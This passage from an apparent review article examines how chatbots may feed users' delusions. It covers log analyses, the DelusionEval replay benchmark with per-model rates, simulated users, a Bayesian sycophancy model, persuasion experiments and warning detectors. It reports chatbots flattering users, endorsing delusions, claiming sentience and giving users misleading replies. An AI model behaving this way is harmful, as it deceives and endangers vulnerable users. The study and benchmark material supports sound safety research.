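Mehta and colleagues report that the chatbot's influence on the user becomes larger than the user's influence on the chatbot after about two messages, but by then both have become small. At the third message, the chatbot's earlier endorsement raises the odds of a delusional user message by about 10%, while the user's earlier endorsement raises the odds of a delusional reply by about 6%.

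Mehta and colleagues found that users' influence is strong but short-lived, while chatbots' influence lasts longer. One delusional message from a user still has more total effect on the chatbot (1.61) than one from the chatbot has on the user (0.92). Average influence in the logs is higher from chatbot to user only because chatbots endorsed delusions more than twice as many times as users did. It is uncertain which average is higher, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.21 to 0.48 from chatbot to user, and 0.11 to 0.48 from user to chatbot).

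The chatbot's influence on the user varied less from person to person than the user's influence on the chatbot (the standard deviations of the coefficients were 0.62 and 2.39). If these estimates are right, almost everyone's messages became more delusional after delusional replies, but the team warns that 19 people are too few to estimate this variation well.

### Why the chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest effect

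A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already told a user that a portal is open, a reply that fits the conversation will tend to treat the portal as real.

Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because its delusional replies can continue after the user's push has ended. Suppose a user endorses a delusion once and then goes back to ordinary subjects. The chance that the chatbot's second reply endorses the delusion is 9% if its first reply didn't, close to the usual 7%, and 21% if its first reply did, even though most of the user's influence has gone by then. After five delusional replies in a row, the chatbot's own influence is enough to raise the chance of another to 60%.

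The chatbot's influence on itself was also the most persistent in the real logs. It raised the odds of a delusional reply at least 7.4-fold for 26% of chatbot messages, while the user's influence on themselves raised the odds that much for only 3% of user messages. To see how long periods of strong influence lasted, the team measured how well the influence at one message predicted the influence several messages later. The correlation remained clearly above zero for up to 17 chatbot messages for the chatbot's influence on itself, but for only four for the user's influence on the chatbot.

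However, chatbots were not much more consistent than people. Their self-influence had a half-life of 2.52 messages, compared with 2.40 for users, and the confidence intervals overlap. A delusional message from a chatbot had about a third more total effect on the same speaker's later messages than one from a user (4.03 against 3.00). The averages in the logs differ much more (1.09 against 0.39), mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions more often. Self-influence may be one reason they did, so the model can't fully separate frequency from consistency.

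Mehta and colleagues contrast this result with the common view that sycophancy drives the spirals. They divide sycophancy into the chatbot mirroring the user and the chatbot reinforcing the user's belief, and find both weaker than the chatbot's consistency with itself. But steady sycophancy could also produce a long run of delusional replies. If a user keeps hinting at a belief in ways the annotator misses, and the chatbot agrees every time, its agreement will show up in the model as consistency with itself.

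The finding is still useful for testing chatbots. A common test is to give a model a user's delusional message and grade the reply. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether a model can recover after endorsing a delusion.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Much of the chatbot's apparent influence on the user could come from the subject they are discussing. Suppose half of a user's conversations are about a secret theory and half are about cooking. In conversations about the theory, the user endorses a delusion in 40% of messages and the chatbot in 60%, each at random and regardless of what the other has just written. In conversations about cooking, neither ever does. When the user's last message did not endorse a delusion, the next one will do so 40% of the time if the chatbot's last reply endorsed one, but only 8% of the time if it didn't. The chatbot appears to have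 a large influence, but the difference arises because it endorses delusions only in conversations about the theory, where the user often does too.

The model can have this problem because it uses a single baseline for all of a person's conversations. Differences between conversations about a theory and conversations about cooking can then look like influence between messages, including the chatbot's influence on itself. A separate baseline for each conversation would help, but it wouldn't account for changes of subject within a conversation. Mood could have a similar effect, since a user who becomes more agitated over an evening might write more delusional messages and also prompt more delusional replies, for example by asking leading questions.

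Ordinary conversation has the same structure. If someone labeled the messages in a chat about football by whether they mentioned the goalkeeper, the same model would probably show that each side influences the other and stays consistent with its own earlier messages. Fitting the model to a comparison group of harmless conversations would show whether delusional conversations are unusual in this respect.

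Label errors are another concern. In the small validation test, a quarter to a third of the delusion flags were wrong, and the annotator missed about one real case in five. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the model nevertheless treats every label as correct.

If an annotator misses a user's delusional message, the chatbot can appear to have introduced a belief that the user already held. Suppose a user who has long believed in a portal writes, "It happened again last night." The annotator misses the meaning and labels the message ordinary, but the chatbot has the earlier conversation to draw on and replies that the portal is responding to him. He answers, "I knew it." The annotator labels both the reply and his answer delusional, so the first delusional label falls on the chatbot's message.

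The annotator also received the three preceding messages, so someone who wrote only "Yes, exactly" might be labeled as endorsing a delusion because the chatbot had just stated one. That label may often be right, but it depends partly on the chatbot's words, which can inflate the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence on the user.

This leakage is inferred from the labeling method and has not been measured, but the estimated decay rates show how much it could matter. When messages alternate, the three before a user's message include the chatbot's last two replies. In the model, that window contains 82% of the chatbot's total influence on the user, and the equivalent window contains 95% of the user's influence on the chatbot. The window includes only one earlier message from the same speaker, which accounts for about a quarter of each side's influence on itself. Leakage between labels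 is therefore a more serious threat to the evidence that the two sides influence each other than to the evidence that the chatbot stays consistent. Labeling each message without the other side's text and refitting the model would help to measure the problem, although the annotator would then misunderstand more short replies.

Despite these objections, chatbots may still have affected the 19 people. The one-way model fits worse than the full model, but a model with a hidden subject or mood might fit as well as either. The summary by Mehta and colleagues describes the results as "consistent with feedback loops", which is more accurate than the paper's statement that the results support the hypothesis that chatbots influenced the users.

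### Beliefs, beginnings and longer periods

The labels describe text and, as Mehta and colleagues say, do not measure conviction, distress or clinical state. A user who writes "the portal is open" for the first time, half joking, can get the same label as one who has just quit a job because of that belief. The team nevertheless suggests that chatbots may worsen delusions by strengthening people's conviction and leading them to think about the delusions more. The logs give some evidence that people kept writing about their delusions, but a run of similar messages can't show that anyone became more certain.

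The model also doesn't identify who started each delusion. Mehta and colleagues suggest that users set delusions off and chatbots keep them going, but they infer this from how strongly a user's message affects the next reply. If anything, the baselines point the other way. Without any influence from earlier messages, a typical chatbot message has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion and a typical user message has a 5% chance. Both figures are so low that false labels could account for much of them. It would be more direct to count which side first endorsed a delusion in each conversation, and the yes-or-no labels the team plans to release should make this possible. The count would still miss beliefs a user had before the first message.

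The model also doesn't cover changes over days or weeks, because every influence returns to zero when a conversation ends. In the model, a user who goes to bed certain they have made a discovery starts the next morning's conversation with no influence from the night before. Real beliefs don't reset like this, and some participants went to great lengths to carry "their" chatbot over from one conversation to the next.

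The study also can't show whether delusional replies become more common a week before a crisis or only on the same night. Its longest pattern lasts 17 chatbot messages, which could take less than an hour, and its model includes no hospital admissions, lost jobs or suicide attempts. Researchers would need dates for both the messages and the crisis, but the data the team plans to release will not include timestamps.

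## Experiments with replayed logs, simulated users and volunteers

A log can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently, and it would be unethical to randomly assign people who are becoming delusional to chatbots that agree or disagree with them. Researchers have instead sent old conversations to newer models, had models play the users, modelled an idealised user mathematically, and tried to change volunteers' opinions. Only the volunteer experiments measure how people react, and they deal with ordinary political views and conspiracy theories rather than delusions.

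### Replaying real conversations to newer models

Moore and colleagues built the *DelusionEval* test from the chats of 18 of the people who had reported harm. They cut the conversations into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages and looked for ones where the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. Eight researchers checked these excerpts by hand and removed identifying details. They kept 677 excerpts, averaging 18.6 messages each.

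The team then tested 16 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4. Each model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which GPT-5.1 scores for the behavior being studied. The team discards that reply, and the next test uses the original conversation up to the user's following message. So if a model tells the user to get some sleep, the next test still contains whatever the original chatbot said.

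This design keeps the words of real users and comes close to the test of recovery that Mehta and colleagues recommended. But the user can't react to the new reply, so the design measures how models behave, not how their behavior affects people.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Ascribes grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
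| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 23.6% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 18.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 49.1% | 37.4% |
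| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 81.8% | 28.0% |

All the models look better than the original replies in the first four columns, but the comparison is unfair because the team chose histories in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies. When the team sent the same histories back to GPT-4o, the combined rate for the four delusional behaviors was 50%, compared with 86% in the originals. We would expect some drop even from an unchanged chatbot, just as users picked on a day of heavy use tend to use chatbots less afterward.

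Moore and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT's memory or hidden instructions made the original replies worse. If so, their test underestimates how often chatbots behave this way in real use. Selection alone would not imply an underestimate, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

The rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4. The rate of delusional behavior fell from 50% in the rerun to 16% with GPT-5.4, and the difference stayed about the same whichever participant the team left out. Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

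A model can also avoid harmful behavior without being much help. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed a delusion but almost never discouraged self-harm. The test counts some harmless behavior against a model. When a user announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated them, and the judge gave the reply the highest possible score for affirmation, which the test treats as a form of sycophancy. The judge's ratings also agree only moderately with people's. The paper's main text gives a kappa of 0.57, but the appendix gives 0.51 for GPT-5.1, the model that did the judging.

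Qwen3.5-397B's reasoning text shows how such replies can come about. A user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's origins. The model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could be alive within the story. It then told the user that this journey was the mission it was born for. The user had no way to tell from the reply that the model was treating the conversation as fiction.

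### The effect of a longer history

The team also gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. The model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant replies with the ordinary histories and in 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

A longer history may matter because of its length or because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate these, the team fitted a regression:

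chance of the behavior ≈ α + β₁ × (extra messages / 100) + β₂ × (earlier share / 0.1)

Each 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and of relationship behavior, such as romance, by about 6. They lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Sycophancy and encouragement of harm did not clearly change. These estimates control for the share of the chatbot's earlier messages that already showed the behavior.

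Because the researchers chose the length, this is better evidence that length itself affects a chatbot than anything in the logs, but it isn't conclusive. Only the longest conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, while the 30.0% baseline includes shorter ones, so the two figures partly describe different conversations. The team used a fixed set of histories to check the results for delusional behavior and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

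The histories may also be easier than those in real use, because the team favored ones that make sense without earlier context. A message like "It's time" could be very dangerous, but it would be a poor candidate for this test because its meaning depends on what came before.

### Simulated users based on Reddit posts

A simulated user can respond to a chatbot's new reply, so researchers can follow a whole conversation. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on Reddit posts. The treatment group came from 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and the control group from people who wrote about subjects like cooking and engineering. The team matched the groups on how much people posted, the kinds of words they used and what they wrote about.

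GPT-5-nano played the users. It received five of a person's posts and wrote one to three sentences per turn in that person's style, for 34 turns with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B. Its use of different kinds of words correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with the real person's posts, and at 0.61 to 0.70 with a random person's. It therefore picked up some of each person's style, but imitating how someone writes is much easier than predicting what would change their mind.

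To measure the language, the team trained a classifier on posts from both kinds of community. The classifier gives a weight to each of 384 numbers that represent a text's meaning:

DelusionScore = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₃₈₄*x*₃₈₄))

The score is the estimated probability that a text is delusion-related. A passage about the world seeming unreal scored about 0.94, and a piece of technical reasoning scored about 0.07.

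The classifier guessed which kind of community a post came from with a balanced accuracy of 93% on posts it had not seen. But when two people read 100 posts and judged the language themselves, they agreed with the community label for only 80%. People who feel unreal often know that the feeling is misleading, so they could get a high score without holding any false belief.

In conversations with GPT-5, the treatment group's average score was 0.75 and rose by 0.021 per turn. The control group's average was 0.37 and fell by 0.013 per turn. Results for the other two models were similar. If the slopes are in fact per turn, the treatment group's scores with GPT-5 must have risen quickly and then leveled off, because a straight line with that average and slope would reach about 1.1 by the end, above the maximum of 1.

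Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that conversations with AI can amplify delusion-related language. The comparison between the groups doesn't establish this, because in the simulation both groups talked to the same chatbots and differed only in who GPT-5-nano was imitating. A model imitating someone from a paranoia forum for 34 turns might use more delusion-related language as it goes on, whatever the chatbot says. Some of the control conversations also came from open datasets such as WildChat instead of the simulation.

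The team's other experiment is more informative. It kept the treatment users but gave the chatbot the user's current DelusionScore before each reply. The chatbots became more cautious, and with GPT-5 the slope changed from +0.021 to −0.019. The chatbot's replies therefore affect what a simulated user writes next. The experiment doesn't show whether they would affect a person's beliefs, since a chatbot could lower the score just by changing the subject.

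### Differences between the ChatGPT app and the API

Most automated tests reach a model through its API, but most people use an app, which may add hidden instructions or safety filters, or switch to another model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the app. Another model, Kimi K2, was instructed to play an open-minded, trusting user who would follow the conversation into delusional thinking if it led there. Fourteen opening messages covered subjects such as signs in everyday noise, secret control of the weather and half-formed scientific theories. For the app tests, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

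This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviors and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. One reply can contain several instances, so the average total per turn can exceed 3.

| Average strength per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
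| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. GPT-5 appeared slightly better through the API, but with only 14 conversations in each column, that difference could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app is too large to be easily explained by chance. The graders often disagreed about individual replies (their kappa for sycophancy was only 0.20), but the overall pattern was the same whichever grader's scores the team used.

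*DelusionEval* also used the API, and Moore and colleagues suspect that their test makes chatbots look safer than they are in real use. But in this audit, the API made GPT-4o look more dangerous. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4o, and neither test included memory of earlier conversations, so it's unclear whether API tests overstate or understate the danger.

Averages also hid changes within conversations. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. One assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early on, then "switched and started to escalate rapidly" after about turn 7, which a five-turn test would have missed.

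Even chatbots with the same model name can behave differently. In August 2025, an automated test found that GPT-5, accessed through the API, showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior on these opening messages. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it in October, helpful behavior was far more common. If a log records only "GPT-5", researchers may therefore not know enough about which chatbot a person was talking to.

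The simulated user sometimes did things no person could do. In one conversation it agreed to call a crisis line, then reported from the ambulance and the hospital while apparently chatting without a break, and GPT-5 accepted the story.

### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether someone who reasons well can still end up in a delusional spiral. The simulated user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the correct way to change a probability in light of evidence.

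Suppose she wonders whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports her opinion, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
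4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Say she starts at 50% and mentions her doubts about vaccines, and the chatbot replies with a report of a severe reaction. She would expect such a report with probability 0.6 if vaccines were dangerous and 0.4 if they were safe, so

P(dangerous, given the report) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

Every reply of this kind multiplies the odds by 1.5. For her to become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, replies that support the idea must outnumber those that oppose it by 12.

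If half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, the chance that the next one supports the false belief is

0.5 × (her belief) + 0.5 × 0.4

At 50% belief this is 45%, so the evidence still tends to pull her back to the truth. A single reply has taken her to 60% belief, where it is 50%. At 90% belief it is 65%, and the replies push her further from the truth. This happens without the chatbot planning to convince her, because she voices the false belief more often as she becomes surer of it, and the chatbot supports whatever she voices.

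The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. This happened very rarely with an impartial chatbot, more often at 10% sycophancy, and half the time when every reply was sycophantic.

Banning invented evidence helped but didn't solve the problem, because a chatbot can still choose which true evidence to mention. Each piece of evidence points the wrong way 40% of the time, so the chance that at least one of two pieces does is 64% (1 − 0.6²).

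Spiraling was also much less likely when the user was warned about sycophancy and tried to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was. But when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, the warned user was still more likely to spiral than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, the flattery became easy to spot. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks also came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but carried on.

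The risk to the informed user is limited, however. If her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she must be correct at least 99% of the times that she becomes 99% sure. If she starts undecided, she can therefore become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. The high rates in the model are for the user who wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. She is "ideal" in the sense that she reasons perfectly from her assumptions, even though this one is false.

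The 50% starting point matters even more. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they have overturned physics would, under the model's rules, mention the idea about once in a million rounds, so the loop would hardly ever start. The model therefore suits open questions better than the implausible beliefs in the logs. For those, something else would have to make the idea seem likely before the loop could take hold, such as a chatbot's mistake, lack of sleep or illness.

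Real users also have friends and search engines, and they can close the app. A chatbot that repeats itself for 100 rounds doesn't give them 100 new pieces of evidence. The model shows that a spiral can happen without bad reasoning, but it can't show how often spirals happen or how many involve bad reasoning.

### Changing the opinions of volunteers

Researchers can ethically try to change people's minds if the stakes are low or they correct any false claims afterward. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed participants' belief substantially in both directions. Participants trusted AI more after it had argued for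 the theory than after it had argued against it.

A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the chatbot to give only accurate information made it far less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy. This fits the mathematical model, in which limiting a chatbot to true statements reduces the danger without removing it. But these participants started out unsure and talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A sycophantic chatbot has no position of its own to argue for, and people in a delusional spiral may not accept a correction as easily.

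Persuasion over weeks appears to be much weaker if the chatbot hides it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

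Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

This suggests that months of chatting do not by themselves change an ordinary user's views, even when the chatbot is designed to change them. How directly a conversation deals with the belief seems to matter more than how long someone has been using the chatbot. This may be partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which would have given the covert version few chances to argue.

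Vulnerable users might react differently for several reasons. The chatbot in this experiment argued against people's views, which people tend to resist. In the logs of people who reported harm, the chatbots mostly agreed with them. Those users also brought up the belief themselves, sometimes in message after message, so the chatbot did not have to wait for the topic to come up. And someone who is sleeping badly or becoming manic may give a chatbot's reply far more weight than a healthy volunteer would.

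An average can't rule out large effects on a few people. If one participant in 1,000 had changed by three standard deviations, the average would have moved by only 0.003 standard deviations.

### Where experiments and logs agree and where they clash

The experiments support the suspicion that chatbots behave worse in long conversations. Moore and colleagues had found more romance and claims of sentience in longer conversations and wondered whether safeguards weaken over many turns. When they added earlier messages to the replayed histories, GPT-5.4 showed more relationship and delusional behavior. The replay experiment can't show whether romance keeps people chatting, because replayed users can't choose to end the conversation.

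Researchers can also use experiments to compare models, which they could not do with the logs because those contained too few conversations with GPT-5. In both the replayed histories and the audit of the app, the GPT-5 models reinforced delusions much less than GPT-4o did. This fits the experience of the woman who tried to reach her dead brother and found GPT-5 harder to manipulate.

The evidence on sycophancy conflicts. In the mathematical model, sycophancy alone is enough to cause a spiral. In the logs, Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages had more influence than its agreement with the user. In the replayed histories, extra length increased delusional behavior but did not clearly increase sycophancy. The conflict comes partly from the methods, because the chatbot in the mathematical model responds only to the user's latest opinion and has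 no memory of its own earlier messages, so they cannot influence what it says next.

Volunteers hardly changed in eight weeks, while some of the people in the logs and case reports came to believe extraordinary things within weeks or even hours. One possible explanation is that a chatbot's influence fades quickly. In the logs, its estimated influence on what a user wrote fell by half in less than one message. If beliefs behave similarly, the effect of an argument that comes up once a week would fade long before the next one, but someone who spends whole days on a secret theory would get each new reply before the effect of the last had worn off.

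## Whether signals in the logs could give early warning

If a false belief grows over days of constant chatting, there may be time to notice and help. A warning signal is a measurable feature of the log that appears before the harm and indicates that harm is more likely. It is useful only if it leaves time to act and distinguishes people who will come to harm from equally heavy users who will be fine. A signal that can't distinguish between these groups would mostly flag people who will be fine, such as novelists and programmers.

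The time available for a warning varies widely. The woman who wanted to reach her dead brother was in hospital within hours of the chatbot's encouraging replies. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties whose illness developed over eight weeks. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually came to discuss deeply personal matters with it. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, so a system that monitored only known patients would have missed him.

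Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that expressive conversations took up a growing share of use for 81% of long-term ChatGPT users. Very few of those people can have been developing a delusion, so the move from a thesis to personal matters, which looks like the first sign in hindsight, would have been a weak warning at the time.

### The candidate signals

| Possible signal | Does it co-occur with harm? | Does it precede harm? |
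|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | Yes, in the logs of the 19 people who reported harm, but without a comparison group | Not shown. Longer replayed histories made GPT-5.4 behave worse, but that test had no live users |
| Frequent or long daily use | Yes, with loneliness and dependence in the 28-day trial | Not shown |
| Late-night use | Yes, with depressive symptoms in donated histories | Not shown, though lost sleep came first in two case reports |
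| Rising affective cues | Not shown for a rise. Strong attachment co-occurs with signs that users adopted false beliefs or acted against their values, as Sharma and colleagues found | Not shown |
| Chatbot claims sentience | Yes, in 18 of the 19 logs, but without a comparison group | Not shown |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | Yes, in the same logs, but most of the annotator's flags were wrong in the test | Not shown |
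| User talks of isolation | Yes, for conversations about loneliness and depressive symptoms. Not shown for delusions | Not shown |
| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | In one log that researchers read | In that log, it came before the user's belief that they were in danger |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | Yes, in the 19 logs | It helps to predict the user's next few messages, but nobody has tested whether it predicts harm |

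None of these is an established warning signal. Most of the evidence comes from people who had already come to harm, or from studies that measured chatbot use and well-being over the same period.

Lost sleep may be the most promising signal, since both patients in those case reports had slept very little. The times of a person's messages could reveal sleepless nights without anyone reading the text. A sudden change from the person's own routine would be more informative than the hour, since night-shift workers and new parents also chat at 3 a.m. Mania keeps people awake, though, so a run of night-time messages may mark the start of an illness rather than come before it. Detecting the illness at that point could still help if it got the person to a doctor sooner.

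### A detector for risky replies

Some researchers look for signals in the chatbot's replies instead of the user's behavior. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at Microsoft for eight kinds of reply. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the other four, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a substitute for people, promises to agree unconditionally, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

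The team wrote prompts to provoke such replies, collected 47,062 responses from several chatbots, and had language models label them. In the detector, a classifier that needs little compute first picks out suspicious replies, and an LLM then judges only those. The detector flags a reply if both agree. On replies that a person had labeled, it had an average precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. Every version the team tested was weakest at recognizing claims of emotion.

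The detector flagged 14.9% of the replies in *DelusionEval*, the test that Moore and colleagues built from harmed users' chats, but only 1.5% of those in a WildChat sample. The WildChat figure may be too high. The detector is supposed to flag a reply only if the LLM judge also flags it, but the judge on its own flagged 0.4% of the WildChat replies.

Moore and colleagues chose their excerpts because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, while most WildChat conversations are brief and practical. So the gap between the two datasets, though encouraging, doesn't show that the detector can tell harmed users from other heavy users.

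Akpinar and colleagues also found that risky replies come in clusters. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next was 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to do so. For replies that claimed emotion, the ratio was 3.6. They see this as a reason to track patterns over time, but differences in subject between conversations could again explain the clustering. Everyone in the data had reported harm, so the clusters can't show who is at risk. The researchers say that linking such patterns to what happens to users will take a separate longitudinal study.

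The eight behaviors the detector is built to flag also leave out one of the most worrying, which is a chatbot telling someone day after day, perhaps for three weeks, that their theory will change the world.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

Even a signal that precedes harm can be of little use if the harm is rare. The base rate, or the share of cases of harm among everything a detector checks, strongly affects how many of its alarms are correct.

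The LLM annotator that Mehta and colleagues used to identify users' delusional messages had a recall of 80% and a precision of 67%, in logs where 15.3% of user messages were delusional. At that rate, 15,300 of every 100,000 user messages would be delusional, and the annotator would find 12,240 of them. If these were 67% of its flags, it would also flag about 6,030 of the 84,700 other messages, a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

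Now suppose a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate checks 100,000 conversations, of which 76 are positive. That was the rate of severe reality distortion potential in the Claude study. It finds 61 of the 76 but also raises about 7,110 false alarms:

share of alarms that are right = 61 / (61 + 7,110) ≈ 0.85%

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are correct. The detector is no worse than before, but more of its alarms are false because it now checks many more ordinary cases.

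The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- It treats messages and conversations as if they were the same unit. A delusional message from a user is also a different thing from a conversation in which the chatbot could distort someone's beliefs.
- It takes 15.3% as the true share of delusional messages, although it is the share the annotator flagged. Correcting for the annotator's errors lowers the false-alarm rate to 5.8%, and about 1 alarm in 96 is then right.
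- It assumes that the error rates are accurate, but they come from a test with only 20 messages for this code.
- It assumes that ordinary conversations cause as many false alarms as the non-delusional messages of people with delusions. Recipes and computer code are probably easier to dismiss. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 1 alarm in 17 would be right.

A detector that does well in its own test can give mostly false alarms when the texts it looks for are rare. Shimgekar and colleagues report 94% precision and 88% recall for their classifier of delusion-related language, but they trained and tested it on equal numbers of delusion-related and other Reddit posts. If its error rates stayed the same where only 76 texts in 100,000 were positive, about 1 alarm in 85 would be correct.

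A detector with 80% recall could wrongly flag at most 0.06% of ordinary conversations if half of its alarms were to be right at that base rate. The average donor in InVivoGPT had 461 conversations. Even at that error rate, about a quarter of people with that many conversations would get at least one false alarm, assuming errors were independent.

Combining signals can help if they are independent. Each alarm from the first detector multiplies the odds of a real case by about 11 (80% divided by 7%). If three independent detectors of that quality all raised an alarm, they would be right about half the time, but all three would do so in only 51% of real cases. Three labels that an LLM assigns to the same text are not independent, because one long role-play could trigger them all. Message times or a brief question to the user would add more information than a fourth label.

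The precision a warning system needs also depends on what happens after an alarm. At 0.85% precision, there are about 117 false alarms for each correct one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a suggestion to take a break, which takes the user a few seconds to read, but it would be intolerable if each alarm led to a call to the police.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would need to begin with people who are still well. They could recruit tens of thousands of chatbot users who agree to share their conversations as they happen. The researchers could write down the signals, thresholds and definition of harm before looking at any outcomes, because signals chosen after reading the logs of people who became ill can easily fit only those people.

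The study should measure harm separately from the chat logs. Participants could answer short questionnaires every few weeks about their beliefs, sleep and daily life. Clinicians who hadn't seen the logs would interview anyone whose answers were worrying, along with a random sample of the others. With permission, researchers would also use medical records to help track people who stopped answering. This would avoid the overlap in the Claude study, where the same model rated both the possible signals and the harm.

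Suppose a participant becomes delusional on 10 June. Researchers would choose several people who were still well on that date and had used the same model about as much. They would compare everyone's logs up to 3 June, and then up to 13 May, to test how well each signal predicted the outcome one week and four weeks ahead. A signal might catch 80% of cases on the day of a crisis but only 10% a week earlier. The chatbot could still use that signal to change its next reply, but the warning would come too late to arrange a doctor's appointment.

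The cut-off dates prevent researchers from using information that nobody had at the time, such as a conversation's final length. The regression by Moore and colleagues depends on final length, but a prospective study could instead use the number of messages so far.

A study that matches people by how much they use a chatbot can't test whether heavy use is itself a warning signal. To test that, the researchers would also need a random sample of all participants, which they could also use to estimate the false-alarm rate among ordinary users.

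The number of people such a study would need depends on how often these delusions begin, which nobody knows. If one user in 1,000 developed one within a year, 50,000 participants would yield about 50 cases, and an estimated recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With four matched users for each case, the researchers would need to examine about 250 chat histories closely, plus the random sample. Most participants' conversations could stay unread.

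Researchers who saw that someone was in danger would have to step in, which might prevent the outcome they were trying to predict. They could set the rules for this beforehand and count an urgent intervention as an outcome. Companies would also keep changing their models and safeguards, so the study would have to record which version each person used.

A warning signal can be useful even if it doesn't cause the harm, but a company can't learn from the signal alone how to respond. To find out, the company could randomly assign flagged users to different responses, such as a break reminder or a more cautious model, and see which group fares better.

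### What companies already do

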